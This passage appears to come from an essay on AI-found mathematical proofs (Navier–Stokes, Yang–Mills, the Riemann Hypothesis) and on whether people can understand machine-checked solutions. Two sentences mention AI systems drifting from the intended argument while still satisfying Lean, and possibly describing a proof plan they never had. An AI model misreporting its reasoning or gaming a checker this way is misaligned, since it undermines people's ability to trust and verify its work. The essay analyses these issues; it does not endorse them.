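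They prove that no algorithm can settle this for every polynomial when there are at least nine other unknowns, even if the algorithm could consult an imaginary device that always tells whether a program will halt.

The proof uses a known result that turns a computer program into a polynomial p. For each input n, the equation p = 0 has a solution exactly when the program stops on that input. So N exists exactly when there is some input on which the program runs for ever. The imaginary device could test the inputs one by one, and would eventually find such an input if one existed. But if the program stops on every input, the search never ends. This explains only why the obvious method fails, but a standard theorem of logic shows that every other method fails too. The authors use definitions with longer chains of "there is" and "for every" to construct harder and harder questions, with no upper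 limit. They conclude that faithful autoformalisation is "harder than any computational problem".

The theorem is much narrower than that slogan. It rules out a translator that gives the right verdict on every possible text, including texts designed to be difficult. It doesn't rule out a translator that sometimes answers "I can't tell", or that asks the textbook's author to prove that N exists. Human translators have no general method for such questions either, yet they have translated a great deal of mathematics into Lean. The authors accept that a good translator would have to report when it can't reach a verdict.

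The theorem also doesn't explain what went wrong with Navier–Stokes, where the two mismatches didn't involve possibly empty definitions. The likelier explanation, given earlier in the paper, is that nothing requires an AI system to follow the written argument if its output only has to satisfy Lean. That problem looks easier to solve, though Meta's experience suggests that having AI models check each other's translations is not yet enough.

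### The Yang–Mills proof

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four known fundamental forces. To solve the Millennium problem about it, mathematicians must prove that the theory exists as a rigorous mathematical object and that it has a *mass gap*, which means that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero.

In *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), Peter Woit of Columbia University's mathematics department quotes OpenAI's 26 October announcement that it had proved existence. OpenAI's models had written the proof by 9 September, and the company waited for a Lean version, which it finished on 16 October. It published neither the proof nor the Lean version. Instead, it gave the 1,147-page manuscript to a committee of five physicists, who wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before they released it.

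On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, its members had checked that the Lean code, about a million lines of it, corresponded to the problem. They published the code but withheld the manuscript, which, they said, "we do not claim to fully understand". They had compared the formal statement with the intended problem, which people still have to do when they use Lean, and were willing to vouch for the result without following the whole proof. After complaints about the secrecy, they released the manuscript too, as Woit reports in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*.

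Woit thinks the committee got the comparison wrong. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he points out that the official problem statement, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, excludes "weak existence" unless the proof also establishes further properties of the theory. Weak existence comes from a kind of argument called compactness. For example, the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, and so on has no limit, but compactness guarantees that some selection of its terms does (every second term, say). Different selections can have different limits. Woit says OpenAI proved this sort of existence without the further properties. HeadTopics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* reports that OpenAI acknowledges in its paper that it proved neither a mass gap nor that the limit is unique.

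Woit seems to be right, based on the wording he quotes, that the proof doesn't complete half of the prize problem. The theorem may still be valuable. Witten called it a "very important milestone", though he doubted that it would change how physicists work. As with Navier–Stokes, experts disagree about which problem the theorem solves, but they can all accept that the code is valid.

Within hours of the code becoming public, other groups began using AI agents to write explanations of it. If those explanations are accurate, they could be more useful than the original manuscript, because they would describe the proof that Lean actually checked. But translating from Lean into English can introduce errors, just as translating into Lean can. Bastounis and colleagues warn that someone would have to check that each explanation matches the code.

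### The Riemann Hypothesis

Alpöge's announcement on 20 November consisted of a four-page note and the Lean code, with no written proof. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he left out a full written version because it would have been unreadable. A machine-generated draft ran to more than 250,000 pages.

The work took Alpöge and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, about six weeks. According to Hindustan Times, they started with an easier relative of the hypothesis, one that Sergei Stepanov had proved in 1969. Stepanov relied on a technique from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced it with a series of transformations, and Claude worked out how many the proof needed. He warned in a footnote that his account of Claude's parts of the argument, based on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense".

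The code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Reading a line every second, eight hours a day, would take about 600 days, and nobody can follow mathematics at that speed. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) describes a set of checks by someone it names as Sutherland. A proof checker called con-leche accepted all the code in about three and a quarter minutes, and a second checker, nanoda, took about 28 minutes. A third, lean4lean, at first reached its limit on computing steps in five files, but accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit.

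Sutherland also confirmed that the code proves Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis and uses only the three standard axioms. Another test was whether statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis could also be derived from the proof. This is a sensible way to look for mistakes in a formal statement, since a wrongly worded version would probably not lead to the right equivalents.

On 21 November the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative issued a joint statement certifying that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct", as quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had used several independent checkers on an inert export of the proof. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an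 incorrect proof, though those guarantees must rest on some assumptions, as all mathematics does. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors.

A few days later Hindustan Times wrote that nobody outside Alpöge's team had yet reported confirming that the formal statement matched the real problem. That seems to be a mistake, since the joint statement covers this point. The Riemann Hypothesis is also an easier case than Navier–Stokes or Yang–Mills, because it is a single precise claim that mathematicians have long agreed on, with no optional force and no dispute about what "existence" means. Maynard told *The New York Times* that he was 98 or 99% certain the proof was correct.

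The length of the code is a poor measure of how hard the theorem is. Alpöge wrote that the code "is full of garbage", and he expects most of the argument to prove unnecessary once someone finds a simpler route. People proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s in a form that specialists could read, yet Anthropic's Lean version took 13 million lines. Some of the 17 million lines must be background that any Lean proof of the hypothesis would need, and some must be unnecessary steps. Nobody yet knows how much would remain without them, or whether a person could follow it.

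Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Frank Calegari defended Alpöge, arguing that Alpöge had found the proof and shared it without claiming to have written it in the traditional sense. Both want mathematicians to understand the proof, but if Alpöge had waited until he understood it, others could not have started trying to understand it too.

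On the day of the announcement, the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. The institute considers awarding the prize only after the solution has been published in a qualifying outlet, at least two years have passed, and the mathematical community has accepted the result. Apart from a few computer-assisted proofs, such as that of the four-colour theorem, acceptance has usually meant that experts had read the proof and found no errors.

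## What understanding adds to knowing that a solution works

Anyone who trusts the people who checked the Lean code now knows that the Riemann Hypothesis is true, but almost nobody understands why. Philosophers have tried to work out what such understanding consists of, and their answers suggest ways to test whether someone has it.

### Being told why

Suppose a small boy's house burns down, and his father tells him that faulty wiring caused the fire. (The philosopher Duncan Pritchard uses an example like this.) Because his father is a reliable source, most philosophers would say the boy now knows what caused the fire. But he has no idea how wiring can start a fire, and couldn't say whether a new fuse box would have prevented this one.

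A person can know a fact in isolation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of someone who knows that it is raining without knowing why, or when it will stop. To understand something, a person has to see for themselves how it connects with other things. Even someone who understands a whole subject may not understand why one particular thing in it is so, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* distinguishes these two kinds of understanding. Levent Alpöge presumably understands number theory very well, but he doesn't yet fully understand why the Riemann Hypothesis is true.

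The philosopher Alison Hills lists the abilities the boy lacks. She says someone who understands why a claim is true can follow an explanation of it and give one in their own words. They can work out the claim from the reason, and the reason from the claim. The hardest part is that they can also do this in similar cases that nobody has explained to them. The father could get his son to memorise a paragraph about overheating cables, but the boy probably still couldn't explain a fire next door caused by an overloaded extension lead. Other philosophers, such as Kareem Khalifa, think a person already needs these abilities to know a correct explanation. On either view, someone who has none of them doesn't understand.

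People can also feel that they understand when they don't. Carl Hempel, a leading twentieth-century philosopher of explanation, was wary of the notion of understanding because a bad explanation can relieve puzzlement as well as a good one, as conspiracy theories often do. Henk de Regt replied that understanding is different from the feeling of understanding, and that people can have either without the other.

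*Scientific understanding across disciplines* (De Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026) sets out De Regt's alternative account, in which scientists understand a phenomenon if they can explain it with an intelligible theory, and the explanation fits the evidence and doesn't contradict itself. Whether a theory is intelligible depends partly on the scientists, because they need the skills to use it. One good sign is that they can see roughly what the theory implies without exact calculations. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as moving molecules can tell that heating a sealed container raises the pressure inside, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often.

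### Two proofs about squares

Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, also treats understanding as a set of abilities. One of his examples goes back to the ancient mathematician Diophantus, who noticed that 5 and 13 are both sums of two squares (2² + 1² and 3² + 2²), and that their product is too: 65 = 7² + 4². This always happens, and school algebra is enough to prove it:

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)².

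A reader can multiply out both sides, agree that they match, and still wonder where the right-hand side came from. Avigad's other proof uses numbers of the form a + bi, where i is a square root of −1. Multiplying a + bi by its conjugate, a − bi, gives a² + b², called the norm of a + bi. The conjugate of a product is the product of the conjugates, so the norm of a product is the product of the norms. Since every sum of two squares is a norm, the product of two such sums is also a sum of two squares.

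Someone who has grasped the proof with norms also knows what to try next. Using a square root of −2 instead gives the norm a² + 2b², so the product of two numbers of that form should have the same form, and it does. For example, 3 and 11 both have this form, and so does their product, 33, which is 1² + 2 × 4². They should be more doubtful about sums of three squares, because the proof needs a suitable way of multiplying the underlying numbers, and none exists for triples. Both 3 and 5 are sums of three squares (counting 0 as a square), but their product, 15, is not.

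### Testing someone who claims to understand

These accounts suggest several questions for a person who claims to understand a machine's solution:

- Can they explain it in their own words to someone who keeps asking why, and say what each main step is for?
- Can they predict roughly what will happen in a new case before anyone does the calculation?
- Can they say which assumptions it depends on, and what goes wrong without them?
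- If someone gives them a copy with a subtle mistake in it, can they find the mistake and repair it?
- Can they use the same idea on a related problem?
- Can they put the solution away and rebuild it from its main ideas?

The idea that understanding a proof requires knowing what its steps are for is an old one. Avigad quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who observed that most people want to know why the steps of a proof come in the order they do. As long as the order seems arbitrary, they don't think they have understood the proof, even if they have checked every step. Yacin Hamami and Rebecca Morris similarly argue that to understand a proof, a reader must be able to see it as carrying out a rational plan.

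Avigad would add a harder test, since he thinks understanding a proof includes being able to discover it and others like it. That seems too strict, since people often understand solutions of a kind they couldn't produce. But understanding and discovery overlap, because anyone who can rebuild a proof from its main ideas has some of what they would need to find another.

A test of understanding needs new cases, because people can memorise the answers to old ones. The person also has to answer without the AI system's help, or the test will measure what the two can do together. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, like de Regt's theory because it lets them judge understanding by what scientists can do with an idea afterwards, regardless of how they got it. They imagine a computer discovering the best material yet for storing energy.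 The material might transform batteries, but chemists would gain understanding only if they could use the principle behind it elsewhere without another computation.

### The four-colour theorem

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Their proof relied on a computer to check well over a thousand arrangements of countries.

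The strategy was much older than the computer. As Robin Wilson explains, mathematicians assume that some maps need more than four colours, take one with the fewest countries, and show that it can't exist. If this smallest map contained a country with only three neighbours, removing that country would leave a map small enough to colour with four colours. The three neighbours would use at most three of them, leaving one for the missing country. The original map would then need only four colours, so a smallest counterexample can't contain a country with three neighbours.

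Every map contains a country with five or fewer neighbours. If three countries meet at every corner, subtracting each country's number of sides from 6 and adding up the results always gives 12, by Euler's formula. The total couldn't be positive if every country had six or more sides. Alfred Kempe used these ideas in his 1879 proof, which failed for countries with five neighbours. Appel and Haken replaced that case with a long list of larger arrangements. They showed that a smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one of these arrangements, and used a computer to show that it couldn't contain any.

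Someone who has followed this can already pass some of the tests. They can explain what each part of the proof is for, including the part the computer did, and why the argument fails on a doughnut-shaped planet. There the total is 0 instead of 12, so every country can have six neighbours and the proof can't begin. Some maps on a doughnut need seven colours. Mathematicians have also used the same kind of argument on many other colouring problems.

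But nobody has found a single reason why none of the arrangements on the list can occur. We know they can't only because the computer checked them one by one. Robin Thomas helped to find a simpler proof with 633 arrangements, which also needed a computer, but in 1998 he still wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that the theorem was "not yet fully understood".

### Must people be able to survey a proof?

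The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that anyone who accepted the four-colour theorem had changed what they meant by a proof. Traditionally, he thought, a mathematician could survey a proof, meaning go through all of it and check each step. Nobody could do this with Appel and Haken's proof, which only reported that a computer had checked the cases. Tymoczko compared this report to the result of an experiment. He thought it was good evidence, but because it was evidence about how a machine had behaved, mathematics now depended partly on experiments.

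Paul Teller replied that surveying is a way of checking proofs and has nothing to do with what a proof is. A long argument doesn't stop being a proof because a student can't get through it, and computers let people check longer ones. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that mathematicians had always relied on evidence of this kind. Someone who multiplies two long numbers on paper also trusts that a physical process went right. Secco and Pereira (2017) examine the contrast between proofs and experiments using Ludwig Wittgenstein's work, and conclude that some of the supposed problems aren't real.

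Teller, Detlefsen and Luker seem to be right that people can know the theorem is true. Computers make fewer slips than people in long calculations, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier removed most of the remaining doubt by having a proof assistant similar to Lean check a version of the proof in full. But Tymoczko was also right that readers reach a point in the proof where they can't follow it further, and Gonthier's check didn't change that.

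William Thurston, a Fields Medalist, thought the controversy arose because mathematicians wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true. In a 1994 essay that Avigad quotes, he wrote that it had little to do with doubts about the theorem or its proof. He compared the mathematicians to people with their first computer, who might print out the first 10,000 primes, only to find that they didn't really want the list.

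He probably understated the doubts. According to the blog post *the four color theorem* (2009), people found a number of wrong details in Appel and Haken's proof, and some suspected that the later proof was the first complete one. Appel and Haken wrote that mathematicians were dismayed by the unprecedented use of computers and the length of the calculations, which could make a proof hard to trust as well as hard to understand. If the unease had only been about trust, Gonthier's check should have ended it. But a proof that people could read would still be very welcome.

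### When no person designed the strategy

Haken didn't think he and Appel deserved full credit, because four earlier generations had worked on the problem. "We did the last 20 percent," he said. The computer's part was tedious, but even readers who skipped it knew what it was for.

Readers of the newest AI proofs don't have this advantage. Even Alpöge is unsure of his account of Claude's part in the Riemann Hypothesis proof, and nobody can yet tell which lines are routine and which contain the decisive idea. By Poincaré's standard, this gap is much worse than the one in the four-colour proof, because people don't know why the steps come in the order they do. Readers can usually ask a human author what the plan was. They can ask an AI system too, but if it found the proof by trying many things, it may describe a plan it never had.

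People have sometimes come to understand things that a computer found and nobody had planned. Krenn and colleagues give an example from calculations of how ammonia behaves under very high pressure. Researchers expected densely packed ammonia molecules, but the calculations gave alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄. The researchers recognised this as spontaneous ionisation, a process familiar from acid-base chemistry in which one molecule gives up a hydrogen nucleus to another. They can now apply the principle to other substances under pressure without running a simulation, so they pass de Regt's test. Krenn and colleagues also judged that AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, had not yet given scientists this kind of understanding, though it might later help them gain it.

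### Can a community understand what no member does?

Probably nobody understands every detail of the classification of the finite simple groups, a theorem that about a hundred mathematicians proved over many thousands of pages. It still makes sense to say that mathematicians understand it as a group, because someone can answer a question about any part, and the others know whom to ask. But if a hundred specialists each understood one section of a machine's proof, and nobody could say how the sections fitted together, the group would not understand the proof.

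An AI system might also have part of the understanding that people lack. Avigad's account allows this, because it applies whether the abilities belong to students, algorithms, neural networks or whole communities over time. On that view, a group of people and machines could understand a proof that the people in it did not.

Heidari and Mohseni don't rule this out. They say it would be hard to exclude AI systems from the scientific community if they could answer for their claims as scientists do, though current systems can't. But they argue that such a system's understanding would not count towards *human* understanding, which they consider an essential aim of science. This is partly true by definition, but their practical argument is stronger. A physicist who relies on a chemist can question her and hold her responsible. People who depend on an AI system that nobody understands may be able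 to repeat its explanations, but they gradually lose the ability to challenge them.

An AI system could also teach someone its part of the proof. If that person could then pass the tests on their own, the community would have filled the gap in its understanding. If the group could pass only while the system was running, its human members would still not understand the proof.

### Feeling sure

People often overestimate how well they understand things. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of everyday objects, such as zips and flush toilets, and then to explain in detail how the objects worked. After trying to explain, people rated their understanding lower.

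In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) argue that AI will make scientists more likely to overestimate what they understand. No scientist can know everything, so scientists rely on the knowledge of colleagues they trust. If they come to treat an AI tool as another such colleague, they may mistake what it can explain for something they understand themselves. Messeri and Crockett cite experiments in which people were more willing to trust AI under conditions that are common in research: when a task seemed objective, needed careful reasoning or became more difficult, or when they had a lot of work.

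They also warn of illusions that could affect a whole field. Researchers may believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools. They may also believe the tools have no point of view, although the training data and the developers' choices give them one. A scientist could pass every test on the list and still have these illusions, because the tests cover a single solution, not the ones nobody looked for.

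Messeri and Crockett's article makes its argument without an experiment, and later experiments support it only in part. In 2025 Daniela Fernandes, Robin Welsch and colleagues reported that people who used ChatGPT on 20 logic problems from a law school admission test scored about 3 points better than usual but overestimated their scores by about 4. The people who knew most about AI estimated their scores least accurately. The study shows that participants misjudged their performance, but they may not have misjudged how well they understood the problems.

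Also in 2025, Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun had people read about a topic in either an AI summary or ordinary web pages, and then write advice about it. People who read the summary wrote shorter and more generic advice, so they had apparently learned less. But they also felt they had learned less, so they were not under an illusion about how much they had learned.

Neither experiment tested experts who had spent weeks on a difficult solution. The mathematicians who read OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper seemed well aware of how little they had understood. AI-written explanations of the Yang–Mills code may be more likely to mislead people, because a clear explanation can make readers feel they understand the proof even if the explanation doesn't match the code.

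### When it is enough that a solution works

Some philosophers doubt that understanding is worth much in itself. *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge* (Grimm, 2006) mentions J. D. Trout's view that it is merely a "subjective feeling". The tests are a good answer, since someone can feel sure and still fail them. But a critic could accept that the abilities are real and say that people value them mainly for their results. In the past, people often had to understand how something worked to predict or control it reliably. If AI systems can provide the predictions and control directly, understanding may matter much less.

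Doctors have long prescribed drugs that nobody fully understands, which gives this view some support. Mathematics is an even clearer example, because many published theorems assume that the Riemann Hypothesis is true. If the Lean proof is correct, mathematicians can now drop that assumption from all of them without having to understand the proof.

When something fails, engineers often need an explanation that helps them redesign it. De Regt and colleagues describe how the builders of early steam engines had to work out their own explanations of pressure, corrosion and weak materials to stop boilers from exploding, long before anyone had a theory of thermodynamics. A reliable forecast of when a boiler would burst would have been useful, but they couldn't have used it to work out what to change.

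With a good enough AI system, they could ask for the new design and each one after it. As long as they can test each design and the system stays available, they would seem to lose nothing in practice. Understanding would matter more if the system started making mistakes that their tests missed, or if they had to work without the system. For Thurston, though, mathematics succeeds only if people understand it and think about it more clearly. By that measure, the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis has achieved very little so far, no matter how many other theorems depend on it.

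## Whether every solution has an explanation people can follow

Mathematicians have begun trying to understand Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Michael Rubinstein posted a draft explanation of its methods within two days, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). An explanation may also come from a different proof. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that mathematicians are still checking a rival 900-page draft proof, which Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

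Calling a solution "beyond human understanding" could mean that nobody has explained it yet, that its explanation is too long or too strange for people to take in, or that it has no explanation shorter than itself. The first claim is easy to check, but the other two are much harder to support because they are about explanations that nobody has found.

### A short sentence with a very long proof

Logicians can show that some short statements have only very long proofs. In 1936 Kurt Gödel announced a result on this subject, now known as the speed-up theorem. To see the idea, take a system of axioms and rules, S, that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and consider this sentence:

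*This sentence has no proof in system S shorter than n symbols.*

Here n is a fixed number, such as a billion. Suppose the sentence is false. Then it has a proof in S shorter than a billion symbols, so a false sentence is provable in S. This can't happen if S is sound, meaning that everything provable in it is true. So the sentence is true, and any proof of it in S has at least a billion symbols.

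Such a proof exists. Only finitely many strings have fewer than a billion symbols, so a proof in S could consist of checking each one and showing that it doesn't prove the sentence. That proof would be far too long to fit in the universe. There may be shorter proofs, but none with fewer than a billion symbols.

Yet the argument two paragraphs ago also proved the sentence in a few lines, by assuming that S is sound. That assumption can't be proved within S, but adding it to S gives a stronger system in which the sentence has a short proof. Making n larger adds only a few digits to that proof. In general, there is no computable limit to how much a stronger system can shorten some proofs.

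The stronger system has a troublesome sentence of its own, and so does every system after it. No computer program can take the length of a theorem of S and calculate an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. If one could, a computer could decide whether any given statement is a theorem of S by checking every string up to that limit, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that this is impossible. So some fairly short theorems must have extraordinarily long proofs.

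People can sometimes understand why a theorem is true even when its proof in S has to be very long. Anyone who followed the argument about Gödel's sentence, for example, knows why it is true. An explanation can also be much shorter than a proof because it leaves out most of the steps. A proof of ten thousand pages may have a two-page outline that a mathematician can grasp, and this is partly the case for the four-colour theorem. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) considers the possibility that what mathematicians regard as good reasons for a theorem do not always lead to equally good proofs.

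### Incompressible solutions

The claim that a solution has no explanation shorter than itself resembles an idea that Andrey Kolmogorov and others developed in the 1960s. They measured the complexity of a string of symbols by the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A short program can print the first million digits of π, but the shortest program that prints a record of a million coin tosses is almost certainly about as long as the record.

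A string is incompressible if no program shorter than the string prints it. Such strings must exist, because there are too few short programs. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but the number of programs with fewer than n bits is at most

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1.

There are more strings of any given length than there are shorter programs, and each program prints at most one string, so at least one string of that length has no program shorter than itself. By the same counting, fewer than one in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter.

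It is harder to show that a particular string is incompressible. Gregory Chaitin proved that for any sound formal system there is a number L such that nobody can prove within it, for any particular string, that the string's shortest program is longer than L. If there were such a proof for every L, a program could search through the system's proofs until it found one, then print the string. The program would need only some fixed code and the digits of L, so for a large enough L it would be shorter than L. But this contradicts the proof it found, which showed that the string has no program that short.

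People may fail for centuries to find a shorter description of a machine's solution and still be unable to prove that none exists. Even a very short description may explain nothing. A program of perhaps a page could try every possible Lean file in turn until it found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Given an enormous amount of time, it would print one, if one exists. That proof would be simple by Kolmogorov's measure, but reading the program would not help anyone understand why the hypothesis is true.

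Incompressible things can also have good explanations. The shortest description of the exact positions of the molecules in a sealed container is about as long as a list of them. But the pressure in the container has a simple explanation that ignores almost all of that detail. Incompressibility prevents a short explanation only when most of the details matter.

### A proof of 200 terabytes

Three whole numbers a, b and c form a Pythagorean triple if a² + b² = c², as 3, 4 and 5 do. The American mathematician Ronald Graham offered a prize for settling whether someone could colour every whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. Making the odd numbers red and the even numbers blue doesn't work, for example, because 6, 8 and 10 form a triple and are all even.

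Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that however the whole numbers from 1 to 7825 are coloured with two colours, some three of the same colour satisfy a² + b² = c². The numbers from 1 to 7824 can be coloured to avoid this, and a computer can find such a colouring in about a minute, which anyone can then check. The proof for 7825 had to rule out all 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings, vastly more than any computer could try one by one.

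They used a SAT solver, a program that tests whether a long list of simple logical conditions can all be true together. Heule and Kullmann (2017) explain the method in *The Science of Brute Force* with an easier problem, colouring each number from 1 to 9 red or blue so that no three different numbers with a + b = c share a colour. Suppose 1 and 3 are both blue. Then 2 must be red, because 1 + 2 = 3, and 4 must be red, because 1 + 3 = 4. So 6 must be blue, because 2 + 4 = 6. Then 7 and 9 must be red, because 1 + 6 = 7 and 3 + 6 = 9. But 2, 7 and 9 are now all red, which breaks the rule because 2 + 7 = 9. This rules out 128 of the 512 colourings, and the solver needs only six such cases to rule out all of them.

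The Pythagorean triples problem required about a million cases. A cluster with 800 processor cores worked through them in two days, and the full proof filled almost 200 terabytes. The team published a 68-gigabyte certificate from which anyone can rebuild the proof. In *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking*, Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp (2016) used about 2,600 days of processor time to rebuild the proof and confirm it with a formally verified checker.

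People understood the method and could have followed any single case, but they learned almost nothing from this about why every colouring fails. In *Everything's Bigger in Texas "The Largest Math Proof Ever"*, Heule wrote that a shorter proof would have been preferable. He and Kullmann called short statements that have only very long proofs *alien*. They suspected that the statement that gives the exact number, 7825, would always be alien, but allowed that someone might find an ordinary proof of the general statement that every colouring of all the whole numbers fails somewhere.

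For ten years nobody found a proof for two colours that people could follow. In July 2026, *Pythagorean triples in level sets of completely multiplicative functions* still cited only the computer search for that case. Two months later, Leng (2026) gave a proof of a few pages in *A new proof of two-color partition regularity of Pythagorean triples*. ChatGPT had found the argument, and Leng rewrote it with more detail.

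The main idea is easy to follow. The two colours are represented by 1 and −1. Each triple has a total, found by multiplying its colours together in pairs and adding the three products. If all three numbers have the same colour, the total is 3. Otherwise one pair matches and two don't, so the total is −1. If some colouring avoided every single-coloured triple, every triple would have a total of −1.

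Leng averages these totals over a chosen family of triples. As the family grows, the averages of two of the products approach the square of the average colour, and the average of the other approaches the squared length of a vector. None of these limits can be negative, so they can't add up to −1, and no such colouring exists. Most of the paper proves that the averages behave this way, using tools that Nikos Frantzikinakis and others had developed for related problems.

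A reader who understands this can also see a difficulty with three colours. The numbers in a triple might all have different colours, so a single total no longer covers every case that avoids a match. Leng had first asked ChatGPT to settle the question for any number of colours, and after ten hours it had found neither a proof nor a counterexample. Mathematicians haven't settled it either. Heule and Kullmann found that three colours are enough for the numbers up to ten million, and thought people might never learn whether three colours eventually fail.

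For a decade it seemed that the general statement for two colours might have no readable proof, but then Leng found one. The proof shows that every colouring must fail somewhere, but not where, so it doesn't explain the number 7825. The limit may be 7825 rather than, say, 7610 only because the cases come out that way. (The databases that list the best move in every chess position with only a few pieces may be similar.) But nobody has proved that 7825 has no simpler explanation, and Chaitin's theorem suggests that such claims are very hard to prove.

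### Circuits that no engineer designed

In the 1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used artificial evolution to design a circuit on a programmable chip. His computer began with random configurations, tested each one on the real chip, and bred new configurations from the best. After a few thousand generations, the circuit could distinguish a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one. It had no clock, which an engineer would normally use to measure time.

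Thompson had let the circuit use 100 of the chip's cells, and found that only about a third mattered. A few of these had no connection that could affect the output in a conventional design, yet the circuit worked worse when he disabled them. It also worked worse on other parts of the chip or when the temperature changed much.

Evolution had used physical quirks of one piece of silicon, so the configuration didn't fully describe the solution. Its length wasn't the difficulty, since it took up only 1,800 bits, less than a short paragraph of text. Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later explained much of how the circuit worked. Some tiny physical effect altered the behaviour of loops in the circuit, and the loops amplified it into a steady output. The two researchers ruled out several possible causes of the effect, including the chip heating itself, but did not identify it. There is no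 reason to think the effect was beyond human understanding, since finding it would have meant taking more measurements on one old chip.

In 2024 a team led by Kaushik Sengupta of Princeton University reported using deep learning to design parts of radio-frequency chips, which handle wireless signals. A neural network predicted how each layout would behave, quickly enough for a search program to try a great many. Some of the resulting chips outperformed conventional designs. The metal patterns look random, and Sengupta said people couldn't really understand the layouts.

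Engineers know the physics of these chips very well and can calculate the electric and magnetic fields in any layout, but they can't describe the layouts the search found as they would a conventional one, in which one part filters the signal and another splits it. The search selected layouts for performance, whether or not they had separate parts. If nearly every piece of metal affects nearly everything a layout does, an accurate explanation might have to mention nearly every piece. Nobody has shown this, and engineers may have had little reason to look for an explanation, since they can test whether a chip works without one.

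### Ants and anteater farms

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer thinks people may face much larger limits if AI becomes superintelligent. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, he argues that such a system would probably have options that nobody had ever imagined and that human concepts would fit badly. He can't give direct examples, because any option he could describe would be one a human had thought of. Instead, he imagines people whose job is to serve ants.

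In one of his stories, people get satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten the ants, so they breed anteaters on farms and release them next to the colonies. The ants would hate this if they understood it, but nobody could explain to them what an anteater farm is. In another story, people are allowed to do only what ants could recognise, such as leading an infected ant away from its colony. They know how a deadly fungus spreads, but this rule stops them from developing a treatment, and many colonies collapse.

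The stories show what could happen if people were to AI as ants are to people, but they aren't evidence that they will be. Conitzer considers the possibility that a superintelligent system might understand each subject only about as well as a very talented person could after a lifetime of study. People could then still follow its reasons with enough help. He doubts this, partly because humans evolved so recently that they are unlikely to be near the limit of possible intelligence. He also points out that physicists still have little intuitive grasp of quantum theory a century after developing it.

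Neither argument is convincing. More intelligent minds may well be possible, but people often learn ideas they could never have come up with. Physicists use quantum theory to predict new effects and design devices, and they can say where its approximations fail. By the tests that de Regt and others propose, they understand a great deal of it, even if it still feels strange to them. It remains unclear what it would be like for an idea to be as far beyond people as farming is beyond ants, and Conitzer would say this is to be expected.

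A more modest worry is that AI systems will produce theories that predict experiments accurately but rest on concepts nobody can follow. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, thinks scientists would then be unable to argue about these theories or tell when they fail. Scientists might need AI to explain the theories as well as produce them. Jeannot presents this as a risk and gives no example of such a theory.

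### A library of unreadable proofs

In the spring of 2026 the mathematician David Bessis predicted that unreadable proofs would pile up much sooner. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, he expects formal mathematics to split in two. Mathlib would remain a library that people can understand and build on, while a second collection, which he calls "Mathslop", would grow beside it and hold theorems that people know to be true from proofs nobody has understood. A user on the Lean community's forum has similarly suggested that AI systems maintain a separate copy of Mathlib and add long, badly written proofs to it.

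Bessis thinks such proofs add little to mathematics even when they are correct. His example is the company Math Inc's 200,000-line Lean proof of Maryna Viazovska's results on sphere packing, which lacked the clear, general definitions that would have let others reuse its parts. He also imagined an AI company announcing a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis within a year, though he didn't expect exactly that to happen. Alpöge's proof came within months and was more than eight times as long as the one Bessis imagined.

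Bessis expects AI systems eventually to become better than people at organising mathematics, and argues that any mathematician, human or machine, has to organise results to build on them. So most of Mathslop would consist of proofs that could be explained but hadn't been yet. He suspects, however, that a few theorems, such as the four-colour theorem, are too full of irregular detail to have a readable proof.

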